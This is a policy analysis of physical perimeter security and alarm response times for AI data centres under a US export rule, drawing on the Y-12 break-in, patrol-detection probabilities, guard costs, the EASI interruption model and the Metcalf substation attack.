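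The fixed camera was out, so an officer inside the building used one that pans, tilts and zooms. Site policy allowed officers to check alarms with such a camera only if it was locked in position. The camera showed the intruders breaching the barriers, but the officer did not notice them. Another officer silenced a local alarm without looking through the available window or gun port. Officers who heard the hammering assumed it came from maintenance workers, who they said often turned up at night without warning.

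The control room was slow to send anyone. The first officer to arrive stayed in his vehicle to take a phone call from a supervisor, and noticed the intruders only when they walked up and surrendered. He did not draw his weapon or secure the area, and he let them wander around and take things out of their backpacks. A supervisor eventually took control.

An official assessment two months earlier had found a high probability of detecting intruders, and the Inspector General did not dispute the result. But the assessment covered only the alarm system. An AI operator could make the same mistake by buying a sensor with a 95% detection rate and assuming the site has a 95% chance of noticing an intruder.

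Y-12's alarm history also supports the arithmetic about nuisance alarms. When equipment broke, managers sent officers to check each alarm in person, sometimes as a long-term substitute for repairs. A senior security official told the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General that overuse of this workaround, together with false alarms, may have made the guards complacent. The report does not give the number of alarms to compare with the 30 a day in the example.

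The repair backlog built up because Y-12 classed its cameras as "security significant" rather than "critical", which allowed repairs to wait. Pantex, a nuclear weapons plant in Texas, classed its cameras as critical, and the Energy Department required work on critical equipment to begin within 24 hours. Managers at Y-12 received a daily list of faulty equipment, but nobody worked out whether the faults together left part of the perimeter exposed. One company maintained the sensors while another, under a separate contract, employed the guards.

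Y-12 reclassified its cameras within a day of the break-in and began repairs, but one repaired camera failed again within days. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General later investigated the leak of a knowledge test for the guards, after an inspector found a copy in a guard official's patrol vehicle the day before officers were due to take it. POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* quotes the Inspector General's finding that the site had spent more than $50 million on physical security without developing the required comprehensive method for managing and integrating its systems.

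Officials in Washington had not caught the faults either. They rated Y-12 highly based on quarterly reports, which relied on the contractors' assessments of their own work. BIS's export rule had a similar weakness, since operators had to monitor their own fences and patrols and report any failures.

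## Roving guards compared with perimeter sensors

Clause (f) of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, the supplement to the 2025 export rule, allowed an operator to protect the site boundary with either a roving guard patrol or a perimeter intrusion detection system (PIDS). A patrol detects intruders as reliably as a working PIDS only if guards pass very often or the intruder stays in view for a long time. The two are therefore not equal against an intruder who can climb a fence in seconds, although BIS treated them as roughly equal by offering them as alternatives.

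### How often a patrol meets an intruder

Suppose guards pass a given point on the fence at random times, once an hour on average, and an intruder needs five minutes to cut through it. The chance that a guard passes in any one second is 1 in 3,600. The chance that no guard passes in all 300 seconds is (3,599/3,600)³⁰⁰, or about 92%, so the chance that a guard encounters the intruder is about 8%.

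In general, the chance of an encounter is 1 − e^(−t/T), where t is the time the intruder is exposed and T is the average time between passes. For a 90% chance, T has to be t divided by 2.3. If the intruder is exposed for five minutes, guards have to pass every 2.2 minutes on average.

| Intruder's exposure | Pass every hour | Pass every 15 minutes | Pass every 2.2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 seconds (climbing the fence) | 0.2% | 1% | 7% |
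| 2 min 39 s (fence, open ground and outer door) | 4% | 16% | 70% |
| 5 minutes | 8% | 28% | 90% |
| 30 minutes | 39% | 86% | Over 99% |

The first two rows use the times from the earlier example of a saboteur heading for the server hall. The second row favours the patrol, because it assumes that a passing guard would notice the intruder at any of the three stages. Guards would have to pass every four seconds to have a 90% chance of catching the nine-second climb. That amounts to permanently posting someone at a spot that a fence sensor already covers.

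Random timing helps when the gaps between passes are longer than the time an intruder needs. If a guard passes on the hour, an intruder who has watched for two nights will start at one minute past. But when the gaps are shorter than that, a fixed schedule is better. A vehicle at 20 km/h takes nine minutes to go round a three-kilometre perimeter, so two vehicles half a lap apart pass every point every 4.5 minutes. An intruder who has to work in one place for five minutes without a break cannot avoid them. With random timing, it would take five vehicles to have even a 90% chance of passing the intruder in those five minutes.

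The two evenly spaced vehicles do little to stop a climber, who can wait for one to pass and then has more than four minutes before the next arrives. They would also miss someone who cuts the fence in stages and hides in between.

### What the formula leaves out

Guards can see beyond the spot they are passing. A guard driving at 20 km/h who can see 100 metres ahead and behind has each point in view for 36 seconds. With hourly passes, this raises the chance of catching the nine-second climb from 0.2% to 1.2%, and of catching the five-minute intruder from 8% to 9%. At night, the intruder will probably see the headlights first and wait.

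The formula also counts only encounters with the intruder, but guards can find the hole in the fence after the intruder has gone through it. Guards who pass at random times, once an hour on average, would find half of all such holes within 42 minutes. That is too late to stop a saboteur, but it might be soon enough to catch thieves still loading trays. Finding the hole is most useful against secret tampering, which fails if staff learn that someone has been inside and search the racks.

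Deterrence is harder to measure, because an intruder who changes their mind leaves no record. A marked vehicle circling the site probably deters vandals and casual thieves more than a buried cable does. It is less likely to deter a team working for a foreign government, because the team can study the patrol for weeks.

All these figures assume that guards notice every intruder they pass. If guards notice 80% of the time, an hourly patrol has a 6% chance of catching the five-minute intruder, and raising that chance to 90% requires a pass every 1.7 minutes.

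Sensors also depend on people, so a fair comparison applies the same 80% to both. At that rate, the PIDS in the earlier example detects 72% of intruders. A patrol would need to pass every 3.1 minutes to match that against the five-minute intruder.

### How well guards pay attention

The 80% assumption may be too high. In tests for GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025), contract guards caught investigators in 14 of 27 attempts to carry a baton, pepper spray or a multi-tool with a knife into US federal buildings. With so few tests, the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to 70%, but GAO found the result consistent with covert tests by the Federal Protective Service, which oversees the guards.

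Searching a bag differs from patrolling a fence. A person with bolt cutters is easier to recognise as a threat than a small knife under a laptop, but a checkpoint guard is actively searching. If patrol guards noticed intruders only as often as these checkpoint guards noticed weapons, the hourly patrol's 8% would fall to about 4%.

GAO also sent undercover investigators into medical facilities run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. According to Government Executive (2026), staff did not notice or respond in 25 of 26 tests in which an investigator sat in a waiting room and drank from a bottle that appeared to contain alcohol. Guards were nearby in more than a quarter of the cases. Investigators also got into non-public areas at 8 of 16 facilities. Hospitals are full of strangers, so these results probably exaggerate how much guards at a closed site would miss, but they show that people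 may not act even when a guard is nearby.

Neither set of tests measured how attention changes during a shift. In classic experiments from the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a moving pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Someone watching camera screens all night for an intruder has a similar task, but intruders appear far less often than the jumps did.

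A PIDS avoids part of this problem because its operator has to look only when a sensor reacts, whereas a patrol guard has to stay alert for a whole shift. But almost all its alarms have harmless causes. Yadav, Prescott and colleagues (2019) warn in *Current Challenges, Constraints and Recommendations for Reducing Cost of Physical Security*, a study of US nuclear plants, that repeated nuisance alarms make guards complacent, as may have happened at Y-12, and slow their response to real alarms.

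Rotating staff between the control room and the patrol may help with both problems. Nobody then has to watch screens for eight hours, and the person checking an alarm has recently seen that part of the fence.

### What a guard post costs

A post staffed around the clock needs 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays, sickness and training. *Manpower Requirements*, from a US Army course, allows 1,736 productive hours a year for a civilian guard, which raises the number to five. *Security-by-Design* (Evans and McCullough, 2025), a Sandia study of a hypothetical small nuclear reactor, assumes four people per post on rotating 12-hour shifts.

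Estimates of the cost vary widely:

- Median pay for a US security guard is $18.28 an hour, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 33-9032.00*. A year of continuous cover at that rate costs about $160,000 in wages alone, without benefits, overtime or supervision.
- Middleton, Reyes and colleagues (2021), in *Security by Design Economics Analysis for Advanced Reactors and Small Modular Reactors*, assume five people at $90,000 each, or $450,000 a year.
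- The US government spent $1.7 billion on contract guards in the 2024 fiscal year, as GAO reports. Divided among about 13,000 guards, this is $131,000 each, or roughly $650,000 for a post with five people.

The middle figure is reasonable for a site in the United States. Guards cost much less in some of the countries where the export rule would have applied, so patrols are more attractive there.

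Good public prices for perimeter sensors are harder to find. Evans and McCullough put all the security technology for their reactor site, indoors and outdoors, at $6.0 million to $6.7 million, depending on the design. Middleton and colleagues list $833,661 for a perimeter system around one part of their hypothetical plant, and a further $27.5 million for vibration cables, alarms and lights. The two studies describe different hypothetical sites, but the gap is large enough that any comparison with patrols is rough.

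This estimate assumes that a PIDS for a three-kilometre perimeter is priced at $6.7 million and lasts 15 years, though the lifespan is a guess. Middleton and colleagues assume that upkeep of security electronics costs 10% of the purchase price each year. On these assumptions, the system costs about $1.1 million a year, plus $450,000 for someone to check the alarms at all hours.

| Arrangement | Approximate cost per year | Chance of detecting a five-minute intruder |
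|---|---|---|
| One guard, one lap an hour | $450,000 | 8% |
| Five vehicles at random, one guard in each | $2.25 million | About 90% |
| PIDS with an operator | $1.56 million | 90% if the operator recognises every real alarm |

The costs leave out vehicles, interest and the guards who respond. The detection figures for patrols assume that guards notice everyone they pass.

On these numbers, a PIDS is cheaper than a patrol with similar detection if it costs less than about $10.8 million to buy. If the PIDS cost $27.5 million, the five vehicles would be much cheaper, but they would miss nearly everyone who climbs the fence in nine seconds.

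But BIS did not require a patrol to provide similar detection. It set no minimum number of guards or passes, so an operator who wanted only to comply would have chosen the single guard, which was the cheapest arrangement and by far the weakest. The saving is tiny for an AI company, since even the five vehicles would cost less than 0.03% of the $8.5 billion a year that Epoch AI estimates it costs to own and run a one-gigawatt site.

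Spending more on the perimeter is not always worthwhile, however. Middleton and colleagues modelled 70 combinations of equipment and guard numbers at their reactor. The cheapest combination with at least a 90% chance of interrupting the attackers had a fence, badge readers, X-ray machines, door switches and two guards on site at all times, but no perimeter sensors. Its chance of interruption was 93%, and adding guards did not raise it until there were six.

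All the inputs were hypothetical. Attackers at a reactor probably have to get through a lot of concrete after they set off a door alarm, so that alarm can give guards enough time to respond, whereas the saboteur in the server hall example needs only three minutes after the inner door opens. An operator with a strong enough building could reasonably spend less on the fence.

### Patrol robots and drones

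Dunton reports that data centre owners are adopting new security technology, including robots, camera analytics and remote monitoring centres, and that a main reason is to rely less on on-site guards. They aim to replace guards at fixed posts with automated detection and give the remaining staff more useful work. Dunton does not give detection rates for robots, so their value has to be judged from what they can physically do.

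At a walking pace of 5 km/h, a wheeled robot takes as long as a guard to go round a three-kilometre perimeter: 36 minutes. Either has about a 14% chance of passing an intruder who is there for five minutes. The robot doesn't get bored, and its thermal camera works in the dark, but passing each point every 4.5 minutes would take eight evenly spaced robots. Someone must also check the robots' reports, and the robots can probably do little about an intruder except record them and sound an alarm.

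A drone flying at 36 km/h could complete the same lap in five minutes. If it needs to charge for as long as it flies, continuous cover takes at least two drones. High winds may ground both on the nights when a fence cable causes the most nuisance alarms.

Drones are probably more useful after an alarm than on patrol. At the same speed, a drone can reach a point a kilometre away in under two minutes and give the operator a second view if the fixed camera has failed or the intruder has moved out of frame. Yadav and colleagues say nuclear plants should explore automation, including drones, to reduce labour costs.

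### Four-hour checks of secure rooms

US rules for classified material offer a similar choice between guards and sensors indoors, but with more conditions. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2001.43 Storage*, an agency that keeps Secret material in an open storage area can either have a cleared employee inspect the area every four hours or install an intrusion detection system (IDS). If the material is Top Secret, the agency must have an IDS in an open storage area. It can choose inspections instead, every two hours, only if it keeps the material in an approved safe.

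DoD goes further in its checklist for rooms with equipment on classified networks, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Information Security (INFOSEC)* (2026). The checklist calls an intrusion detection system "often the best supplemental protective measure" because it detects an intrusion immediately. A site can use random checks instead only if a risk assessment supports them and a senior official confirms in writing that the room has security in depth. The assessment must weigh the threat and the room's weaknesses against any savings, taking into account the cost of the extra staff.

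DoD also defines what a check involves. According to STIG Viewer, the guard must:

- examine every door, every window and every opening larger than 96 square inches;
- walk round the whole outside of the room;
- follow written instructions and record the result.

The site keeps the records for at least 90 days, or indefinitely if a guard has found something wrong. BIS required none of this from a roving patrol, and a guard could have met the wording of its export rule by driving around the car park without getting out.

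Even thorough checks rarely interrupt a theft. If a spy needs 17 minutes to copy a terabyte of model weights and inspections take place exactly four hours apart, the chance that an inspector arrives during the copying is about 7%. The inspector can still find a forced door within four hours. This is valuable for classified papers, because the owner can assume that a document is compromised and limit the damage. Stolen model weights are harder to deal with, because the owner can warn the government and look for the thief but cannot make the model useless.

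Checks also become expensive on a large campus. If a proper inspection of one server hall takes 15 minutes, a round of 40 halls takes ten hours. Repeating the round every four hours would keep two or three guards busy at all times, which means employing about 13 people at a cost of more than $1.1 million a year.

DoD requires staff to inspect the walls even in some rooms that have alarms. According to STIG Viewer, they must check the spaces below raised floors and above suspended ceilings for signs of a breach unless motion sensors also cover those spaces. SCIF rules do not normally require sensors there, so a data centre that followed those rules would have good reason to add regular inspections.

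This ranking applies indoors. Nuisance alarms are far more common at the fence, so the case for sensors there depends much more on having cameras and someone to check the images.

### Guards at the gate in either case

An operator that chose a PIDS might still have had to employ guards, because BIS also required compliance with NIST control PE-3(3), whose wording depends on the edition. Revision 5 of NIST 800-53, quoted in myctrl.tools' *PE-3(3) Continuous Guards*, requires guards 24 hours a day, seven days a week, at the access points the operator selects. Revision 4, as reproduced by STIG Viewer, requires "guards and/or alarms" to monitor every access point, so alarms alone would be enough.

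BIS did not name a revision, but it must have meant the fifth, because the same sentence cited CA-8(3), the facility penetration test, which does not exist in the fourth. An operator therefore needed at least one guard post staffed at all hours, which takes about five people. But revision 5 lets the operator select the access points, so a site with four gates could have put guards at one and locked the others.

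NIST's reasons for these guards are that they can respond faster and can watch areas the cameras do not cover. They do not replace a patrol or a PIDS, because a guard at the front gate cannot see someone climbing the fence a kilometre away. If the same guard also patrols, the gate is unattended for part of each hour.

Under clause (f), operators therefore chose how to protect the boundary between the gates. The patrol option required at least two posts, one at the gate and one roving, and about ten people. The PIDS option required the gate guard, the sensors, someone to check alarms, and responders who could arrive within 15 minutes.

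### Where each works best

A PIDS works best on a long perimeter with cleared land and good cameras, against someone who crosses quickly. According to Yadav and colleagues, a well-chosen sensor that is properly installed and maintained usually has an initial detection rate above 95%. No affordable patrol comes close to that rate against a nine-second climb. An operator who fears sabotage needs the early warning and should choose the sensors.

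Patrols work best while a site is under construction. Dunton reports that some data centres start operating before their perimeter systems do, which forces owners to rely on temporary measures. Patrols also suit small sites where a guard can see most of the fence at once, and they work against attacks that take time, such as the theft of whole racks. Guards can ask strangers on the site what they are doing there, and may notice things that sensors are not designed to detect, such as a ladder left against a wall or a gate that no longer closes properly.

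Sensors also fail, and guards then have to cover for them. Yadav and colleagues describe how nuclear plants post security staff in place of a broken or disabled sensor until someone repairs it. Someone has to stay and watch the affected zone, because an intruder who knows the sensor is out can wait for a roving guard to pass.

US nuclear plants use perimeter sensors together with foot and vehicle patrols. The patrols add little to detection when the sensors work. If a PIDS detects 72% of intruders after assessment, adding an independent hourly patrol raises the figure to 74% for someone exposed for five minutes and to 83% for a crew exposed for half an hour. Yadav and colleagues point out that anyone with enough expertise, time and tools can defeat any sensor, which is a better reason to have both. An attacker who has learned to cross a buried cable without setting it off can still run into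 a guard.

A large AI campus is best protected by a perimeter intrusion detection system (PIDS) as the main detector and a small patrol with irregular timing. The patrol can concentrate on zones with faulty sensors, hidden corners and new construction, and its guards can look for cut wire and test the locks. BIS could have made the two options comparable by setting the same target for both, such as a 90% chance of detecting a person who climbs the fence where it is hardest to see. The nuclear guide's 30-crossing test would work for either option, and a single roving guard would almost certainly fail it on the first crossing.

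## What a 15-minute response time means

Detecting an intruder at the fence is useful only if someone then comes to stop them. The export rule set a 15-minute limit for that response, but did not define when the 15 minutes start, when they end or who has to arrive. Depending on those definitions, guards at the same site could have a 2% or a 57% chance of catching an intruder who needs another ten minutes.

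### The five parts of a response

The times in this table are assumptions, chosen to add up to 15 minutes.

| Part | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission | The sensor's signal reaches the monitoring station | 10 s |
| Assessment | An operator looks at the camera pictures and decides whether the alarm is real | 50 s |
| Dispatch | The operator contacts the responders, who collect their equipment and set off | 2 min |
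| Travel | The responders drive to the site's gate | 9 min |
| Deployment | They get through the gate and the building and find the intruder | 3 min |

An operator can claim a 15-minute response time whether it counts all five parts or only the drive. Counting all five leaves nine minutes for the drive, so at an average of 40 km/h the responders must be based within 6 km of the site. If only the drive counts, they can be based 10 km away, but they will reach the server hall 21 minutes after the alarm.

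Dispatch is often the cheapest part of the response time to shorten. *Vault/Secure Room Storage Standards* (STIG Viewer, 2026), DoD's checklist for rooms with equipment on classified networks, requires staff to monitor the alarms mainly from outside the protected room, ideally from the place that dispatches the guards or police. Monitoring from there avoids a phone call to explain the alarm to a dispatcher.

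Deployment is easy to forget because the responders are already on the site, but police officers who have never visited a campus with 40 server halls may need several minutes to find the right one, and a locked gate can stop them altogether.

American rules for classified material have measured response time from different starting points. The current regulation, in eCFR's *Storage*, requires responders to arrive within a set time of the "alarm annunciation", when the alarm appears at the monitoring station. A rule on Top Secret material in the Federal Register (1995) gave security forces 15 minutes "from time of notification" to reach the alarmed location. If "notification" meant the call to the guards, the 15 minutes did not include time spent assessing the alarm.

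### How to read the clause

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives two options: guards patrolling at all hours, or a PIDS "with a 15-minute response time". The wording does not make clear whether the time limit also covers patrols. American courts often apply a qualifying phrase only to the item just before it, here the PIDS, but they sometimes apply a closing phrase to every item in a list. Including patrols would also make practical sense, because a guard who finds a hole in the fence needs help as much as an operator who sees an alarm.

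Whether the 15-minute limit applies to operators who choose patrols hardly matters if one guard counts as a response, because a patrol vehicle at 20 km/h can reach the far side of a three-kilometre perimeter in four and a half minutes. It matters much more if a response means a team that can stop the intruder. An operator who chose patrols could then have argued that the rule didn't require such a team, and left a single guard with no team to call for help.

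BIS also didn't specify where the responders had to go. In the earlier example, the saboteur climbs the fence and reaches the outer door in 1 minute and 9 seconds. Guards who drive to where the alarm went off will find an empty stretch of fence, even if they arrive in three minutes.

The requirement most naturally means that someone had to reach the scene within 15 minutes of the alarm appearing at the monitoring station, because the regulation on classified storage measures response time this way. One unarmed guard would then have been enough, and the operator could have sent the one that BIS already required at the gate.

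### Where the 15 minutes came from

BIS gave no source for its figure, but it probably came from the IC Tech Spec. The four risk analyses in clause (e) of the export rule match, almost word for word, those that the National Counterintelligence and Security Center sets out in the specification. The specification's next section covers security in depth and allows an accrediting official to extend the alarm response time "to the maximum of 15 minutes". BIS seems to have taken the upper limit from that section and left out the conditions.

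The table's limits for SCIFs come from the IC Tech Spec, and those for other classified material come from the federal storage regulation. DoD applies the same limits to its own Top Secret and Secret material. The rows for SCIFs abroad do not cover embassies, which have separate rules.

| What the alarm protects | Response time |
|---|---|
| SCIF in the United States, closed storage | 15 min |
| SCIF in the United States, open storage with security in depth | 15 min |
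| SCIF in the United States, open storage without it | 5 min |
| SCIF abroad, closed storage | 15 min |
| SCIF abroad, open storage or continuous operation | 5 min |
| Top Secret material in an approved safe | 15 min |
| Top Secret open storage with security in depth | 15 min |
| Top Secret open storage without it | 5 min |
| Secret open storage, where security in depth is compulsory | 30 min |

A server hall most resembles open storage or continuous operation. SCIFs of either kind abroad need a response within five minutes, so the 15 minutes BIS allows data centres is three times as long. An accrediting official can relax the five-minute limit in Categories II and III, where the threat of technical spying is lower or the building is less vulnerable, if the site uses security in depth effectively. The official cannot relax it in Category I.

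The longer limit for closed storage makes sense because the safe adds delay. Abroad, the walls of a closed-storage SCIF must withstand forced entry for five minutes, and a US government Class 5 safe is rated to withstand it for another ten. The total matches the 15-minute response time, but this may be a coincidence, because Class 6 safes are also approved and have no forced-entry rating.

Security in depth is a weaker reason for extending the limit from 5 minutes to 15. An intruder who has to get past other controls first will probably set off an alarm earlier and will certainly take longer. But a fenced compound with a controlled gate qualifies as security in depth, even if the fence has no sensors. In the earlier example, the guards would get ten more minutes to respond, although the fence and the open ground delay the saboteur by just over a minute and a fence without sensors wouldn't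 raise the alarm any earlier.

### What responders to a classified room have to do

eCFR's *Safeguarding classified information* sets similar rules for companies that hold classified material. Responders must find out whether an intrusion has happened and, if possible, help catch the people involved. The responders can be the company's own guards, guards from the alarm company, subcontracted guards or the local police. In exceptional cases, the supervising agency can let the company's cleared employees respond instead.

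The first guard to arrive may not have a security clearance. If the alarm resets and there is no visible damage, the guard doesn't have to go in. If there is damage and the alarm does not reset, the guard waits for a cleared team. If that team takes more than an hour to arrive, the company has to report the delay to the agency by the end of the next business day.

A 15-minute response time may mean only that a responder arrives within 15 minutes and looks at the door from the outside. This is reasonable for documents in a safe, but it does very little against someone who has come to smash a rack.

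The contractor rules are also more lenient about response time. The agency can allow up to 30 minutes for Top Secret material where traffic or distance makes the normal limit impractical, and responders have to meet the limit only 80% of the time. BIS did not say whether its 15 minutes were an average, a maximum or a target to be met in a set share of cases.

### Calculating the chance of arriving in time

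*EASI* (Bennett, 1977) describes a way to calculate how likely guards are to arrive in time. The name stands for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, and Bennett, who worked at Sandia, designed the method to run on a programmable pocket calculator. It produces a probability of interruption. *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model*, a later version for personal computers, defines this as the chance that the response force arrives before the intruders complete their task.

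For a path with one detection point, the formula is:

P(interruption) = P(detection) × P(communication) × Φ((D − R) / √(σd² + σr²))

- P(detection) is the chance that the sensor reacts and the operator recognises the alarm as real.
- P(communication) is the chance that the message gets through to the responders.
- D is the delay: how long the intruder still needs, on average, after the detection point.
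- R is the average response time.
- σd and σr are the standard deviations of the delay and the response time, which measure how much they vary. About two-thirds of responses fall within one standard deviation of the average.
- Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the guards' margin into a probability. It is 0.5 when D and R are equal, 0.84 when the guards are ahead by one combined standard deviation, and 0.16 when they are behind by one.

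Suppose a sensor system detects 90% of intruders, 95% of messages get through, and an intruder needs an average of ten more minutes, with a standard deviation of three. If guards take an average of 15 minutes to arrive, with a standard deviation of 4.5, the fraction is −5 / √(9 + 20.25), or −0.92. Φ(−0.92) is 0.18, and multiplying by 0.9 and 0.95 gives a probability of interruption of about 0.15.

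| Average response | Standard deviation | Chance of arriving in time after an alarm | Probability of interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 min | 4.5 min | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 10 min | 3 min | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 5 min | 1.5 min | 0.93 | 0.80 |

Better sensors would hardly help the site with the 15-minute response. Raising detection from 90% to 99% would increase the probability of interruption only from 0.15 to 0.17. Stronger walls and doors that doubled the delay to 20 minutes, with a standard deviation of six minutes, would raise the probability to 0.64.

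Most of the slow site's 15% chance of interrupting the intruder comes from occasions when its guards happen to be unusually fast. If they always took exactly 15 minutes, they would interrupt the intruder only 4% of the time. Making response times more consistent without lowering the average would therefore make the site less secure.

The next table uses the same formula to show how much the result changes with what the operator means by "15 minutes". The delay stays at ten minutes and the standard deviation at 4.5 minutes.

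| What "15 minutes" means | Average time from alarm to server hall | Probability of interruption |
|---|---|---|
| The average drive to the gate | 21 min | 0.02 |
| The average from alarm to server hall | 15 min | 0.15 |
| A limit from alarm to server hall, met 80% of the time | 11.2 min | 0.35 |
| The same limit, met 95% of the time | 7.6 min | 0.57 |

EASI assumes that the delay and the response time vary independently, but an intruder can slow the guards by blocking the access road or attacking during a shift change. Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, warn that users are responsible for making sure their inputs reflect the real site. There is little data on how long it takes to break into a server hall, so the reliability of a result of 0.80 depends on the accuracy of the ten-minute guess.

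The result also applies to only one path, and an intruder can choose another. Sandia National Laboratories' training tool *Multipath Very-Simplified Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption v. 2.1* therefore searches a model of the site for the paths with the lowest probability of interruption.

### When an alarm comes too late

Bennett and Sasser analyse an example attack on a nuclear facility whose guards are four minutes away. A saboteur climbs a fence, crosses open ground and forces two locked doors to reach a vital component.

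| Detection point | Chance of detection | Time the saboteur still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, halfway across the open ground | 30% | 7.6 min |
| Outer door, once it is open | 97% | 3.6 min |
| Inner door, once it is open | 97% | 0.1 min |

The site has two excellent sensors, but its probability of interruption is only 0.35. The inner door's sensor adds almost nothing, because the saboteur needs only six more seconds after it reacts. The outer door's sensor reacts 24 seconds too late for an average response. Most of the 0.35 comes from the camera, which misses 70% of intruders but gives the guards enough time when it detects one.

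The critical detection point, the last point at which an alarm gives the guards enough time, comes four minutes before the end of this path, while the saboteur is still forcing the outer door. Bennett and Sasser calculate that halving the response time to two minutes would raise the probability of interruption to 0.91. A vibration sensor on the door costs far less than a second guard post and, by the same formula, would have the same effect with the guards still four minutes away, because it would react when the saboteur started to force the door instead of when the door opened.

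However, the 0.91 is slightly too high. Bennett and Sasser assume a 90% chance of reaching the guards, and the formula treats each alarm as a separate attempt to reach them. If the site has only one line, a saboteur who cuts it blocks every alarm, so the probability of interruption cannot exceed 0.90, however many sensors there are. On these figures it would be about 0.88.

For an AI data centre, the critical detection point depends on what the intruder wants to do. The table uses the earlier path, which takes an intruder 5 minutes and 39 seconds from the fence to the racks. The 20 minutes for altering a board is a guess.

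| Aim | Time needed at the rack | Latest useful alarm, guards 15 min away | Latest useful alarm, guards 5 min away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal trays of chips | 30 min | 15 min after loading starts | 25 min after loading starts |
| Copy a terabyte of weights | 17 min | 2 min after copying starts | 12 min after copying starts |
| Alter a board | 20 min | 5 min after work starts | 15 min after work starts |
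| Smash a rack | 3 min | None | 1 min into forcing the inner door |

A 15-minute response is therefore reasonable against bulk theft, barely adequate against copying and useless against sabotage. The operator would have to delay intruders by more than six additional minutes after the fence alarm to give the guards any chance of saving the rack.

These are averages, so an alarm at the critical detection point gives the guards only an even chance of arriving in time. With the standard deviations from the worked example, the alarm has to come about seven minutes earlier to give them a 90% chance. If the intruder is there to copy weights, it would have to come while they were still crossing the open ground. The alarm on the inner door seems early enough on average, but it gives guards 15 minutes away only a 64% chance.

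Guards sometimes need to arrive before an intruder finishes the task. They can still stop chip thieves at the gate, but a spy who sends model weights out over a network or radio link while copying them may have most of the file by the time guards arrive, and nobody can undo the transfer.

An alarm that comes too late to catch the intruder still helps against secret tampering if the operator takes it seriously and searches the racks. This response matters more than whether a guard arrives in 5 minutes or 15.

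### Interrupting intruders and defeating them

EASI covers only whether guards arrive in time. Bennett and Sasser assume that the response force can at least delay the intruders until more help comes, and leave its size and equipment to other methods. Analysts usually then multiply the probability of interruption by the probability of neutralisation, which is the chance that the responders defeat the intruders. If guards interrupt 80% of attacks but defeat the intruders in only half of those, the site stops 40% of attacks.

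The responders who arrive fastest are often the least able to stop an armed attack. An unarmed guard at the gate might reach the server hall in three minutes, which would probably make a lone vandal run away. Against an armed crew like the one at Unigen, the same guard could do little more than watch from a safe distance and describe the attackers to the police. An armed team could confront the crew but costs much more to keep on site, and many countries restrict private guards from carrying firearms. Police are armed in most countries but come from further away and don't know the building.

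BIS required responders to arrive within 15 minutes but did not specify their number, weapons or training. American nuclear rules do specify who responds. The eCFR requires members of armed Tactical Response Teams to requalify at least every 12 months and the operator to keep the records for three years.

Some responses don't need people to travel. Bennett and Sasser allow alternatives to force if they delay the intruder for long enough. In a data centre, an operator who confirms an intrusion could lock the inner doors remotely, disable the ports or erase the keys that decrypt the stored weights. These measures take seconds after assessment, so they could stop someone who needs 17 minutes to copy a terabyte even if the guards are half an hour away. They are much less useful against a saboteur, who may want the machines shut down.

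### The attack on the Metcalf substation

On 16 April 2013, gunmen fired at the utility PG&E's Metcalf substation near San Jose, California. Rebecca Smith reconstructed the attack for the Wall Street Journal in 2014.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:58 a.m. | Someone cuts AT&T's fibre-optic cables in an underground vault nearby |
| 1:07 a.m. | Customers of another carrier lose service after further cuts |
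| 1:31 a.m. | A camera records a flash of light, apparently a signal, and then gunfire |
| 1:37 a.m. | Motion sensors at the fence send PG&E an alarm |
| 1:41 a.m. | An engineer at a nearby power plant, where the phones still work, calls 911 |
| 1:45 a.m. | Transformers start to overheat, and a control centre 90 miles away receives an equipment alarm |
| 1:50 a.m. | A second light signal marks the end of the shooting |
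| 1:51 a.m. | Police arrive at a locked fence, see nothing suspicious and leave |
| 3:15 a.m. | A PG&E worker arrives and finds the damage |

The attackers disabled 17 transformers. PG&E rerouted power and avoided a major blackout, but the repairs cost more than $15 million and took nearly a month.

The police arrived 14 minutes after the first alarm. That would have complied with the export rule on its most natural reading, but the shooting had ended a minute earlier. They arrived 20 minutes after the first shots and ten minutes after the emergency call, which is quick for officers with no special duty to guard the site.

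Most of the delay that mattered came before the police set off. The sensors reacted six minutes after the shooting began, perhaps when bullets hit the fence. A bystander made the emergency call four minutes later. Responders five minutes away who set off as soon as the alarm sounded would have arrived with eight minutes of shooting left. They would have faced people with rifles, so a single unarmed guard could have done little except take cover.

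Cutting the cables lowered the probability of communication, as EASI defines it. An AI site can reduce this risk by sending alarms over two separate routes, such as a buried cable and a radio link, and by treating the loss of either as an alarm. The locked fence shows why deployment needs planning too. Police need a key or a gate code, and someone has to meet them or tell them by radio what the cameras show.

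The attackers also never entered the substation. Walls around a server hall and a guard at its door would not stop this kind of attack. AI campuses have their own substations and outdoor cooling equipment, which someone outside the fence could shoot at in the same way.

### How quickly police arrive

Police response times vary too much for an operator to assume 15 minutes. The crime analyst Jeff Asher found that the average time from call to arrival in New Orleans rose from 51 minutes in 2019 to 146 minutes in 2022. Those averages include minor incidents, and officers reach a reported shooting much sooner. But police rarely give top priority to an unconfirmed alarm from an industrial building.

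Police have good reasons for this, because well over 90% of the burglar alarms they attend in the United States are false. In December 2000, Salt Lake City's police stopped responding to ordinary burglar alarms unless a guard or another witness had confirmed a problem, and alarm calls fell by about 90%. Under such a policy, the operator's guard has to reach the scene before the police set off. If the guard takes seven minutes to get there and the police drive takes ten, the police will arrive at least 17 minutes after the alarm.

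William Spelman and Dale Brown studied serious crimes in four American cities around 1980 and attributed an arrest to fast police response in only about 3% of reported cases. Victims usually discovered the crime too late or waited before calling. A data centre with good sensors and an alert operator avoids much of that delay, so police could be more useful there than these results suggest, especially against thieves who need half an hour to finish.

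Under the contractor rules for classified material, when police are the main responders, the company must get written assurance from the police department that it can respond within the required time. BIS did not require this assurance, so an operator abroad could have relied on a police force that did not know about the arrangement.

### Testing a claimed time

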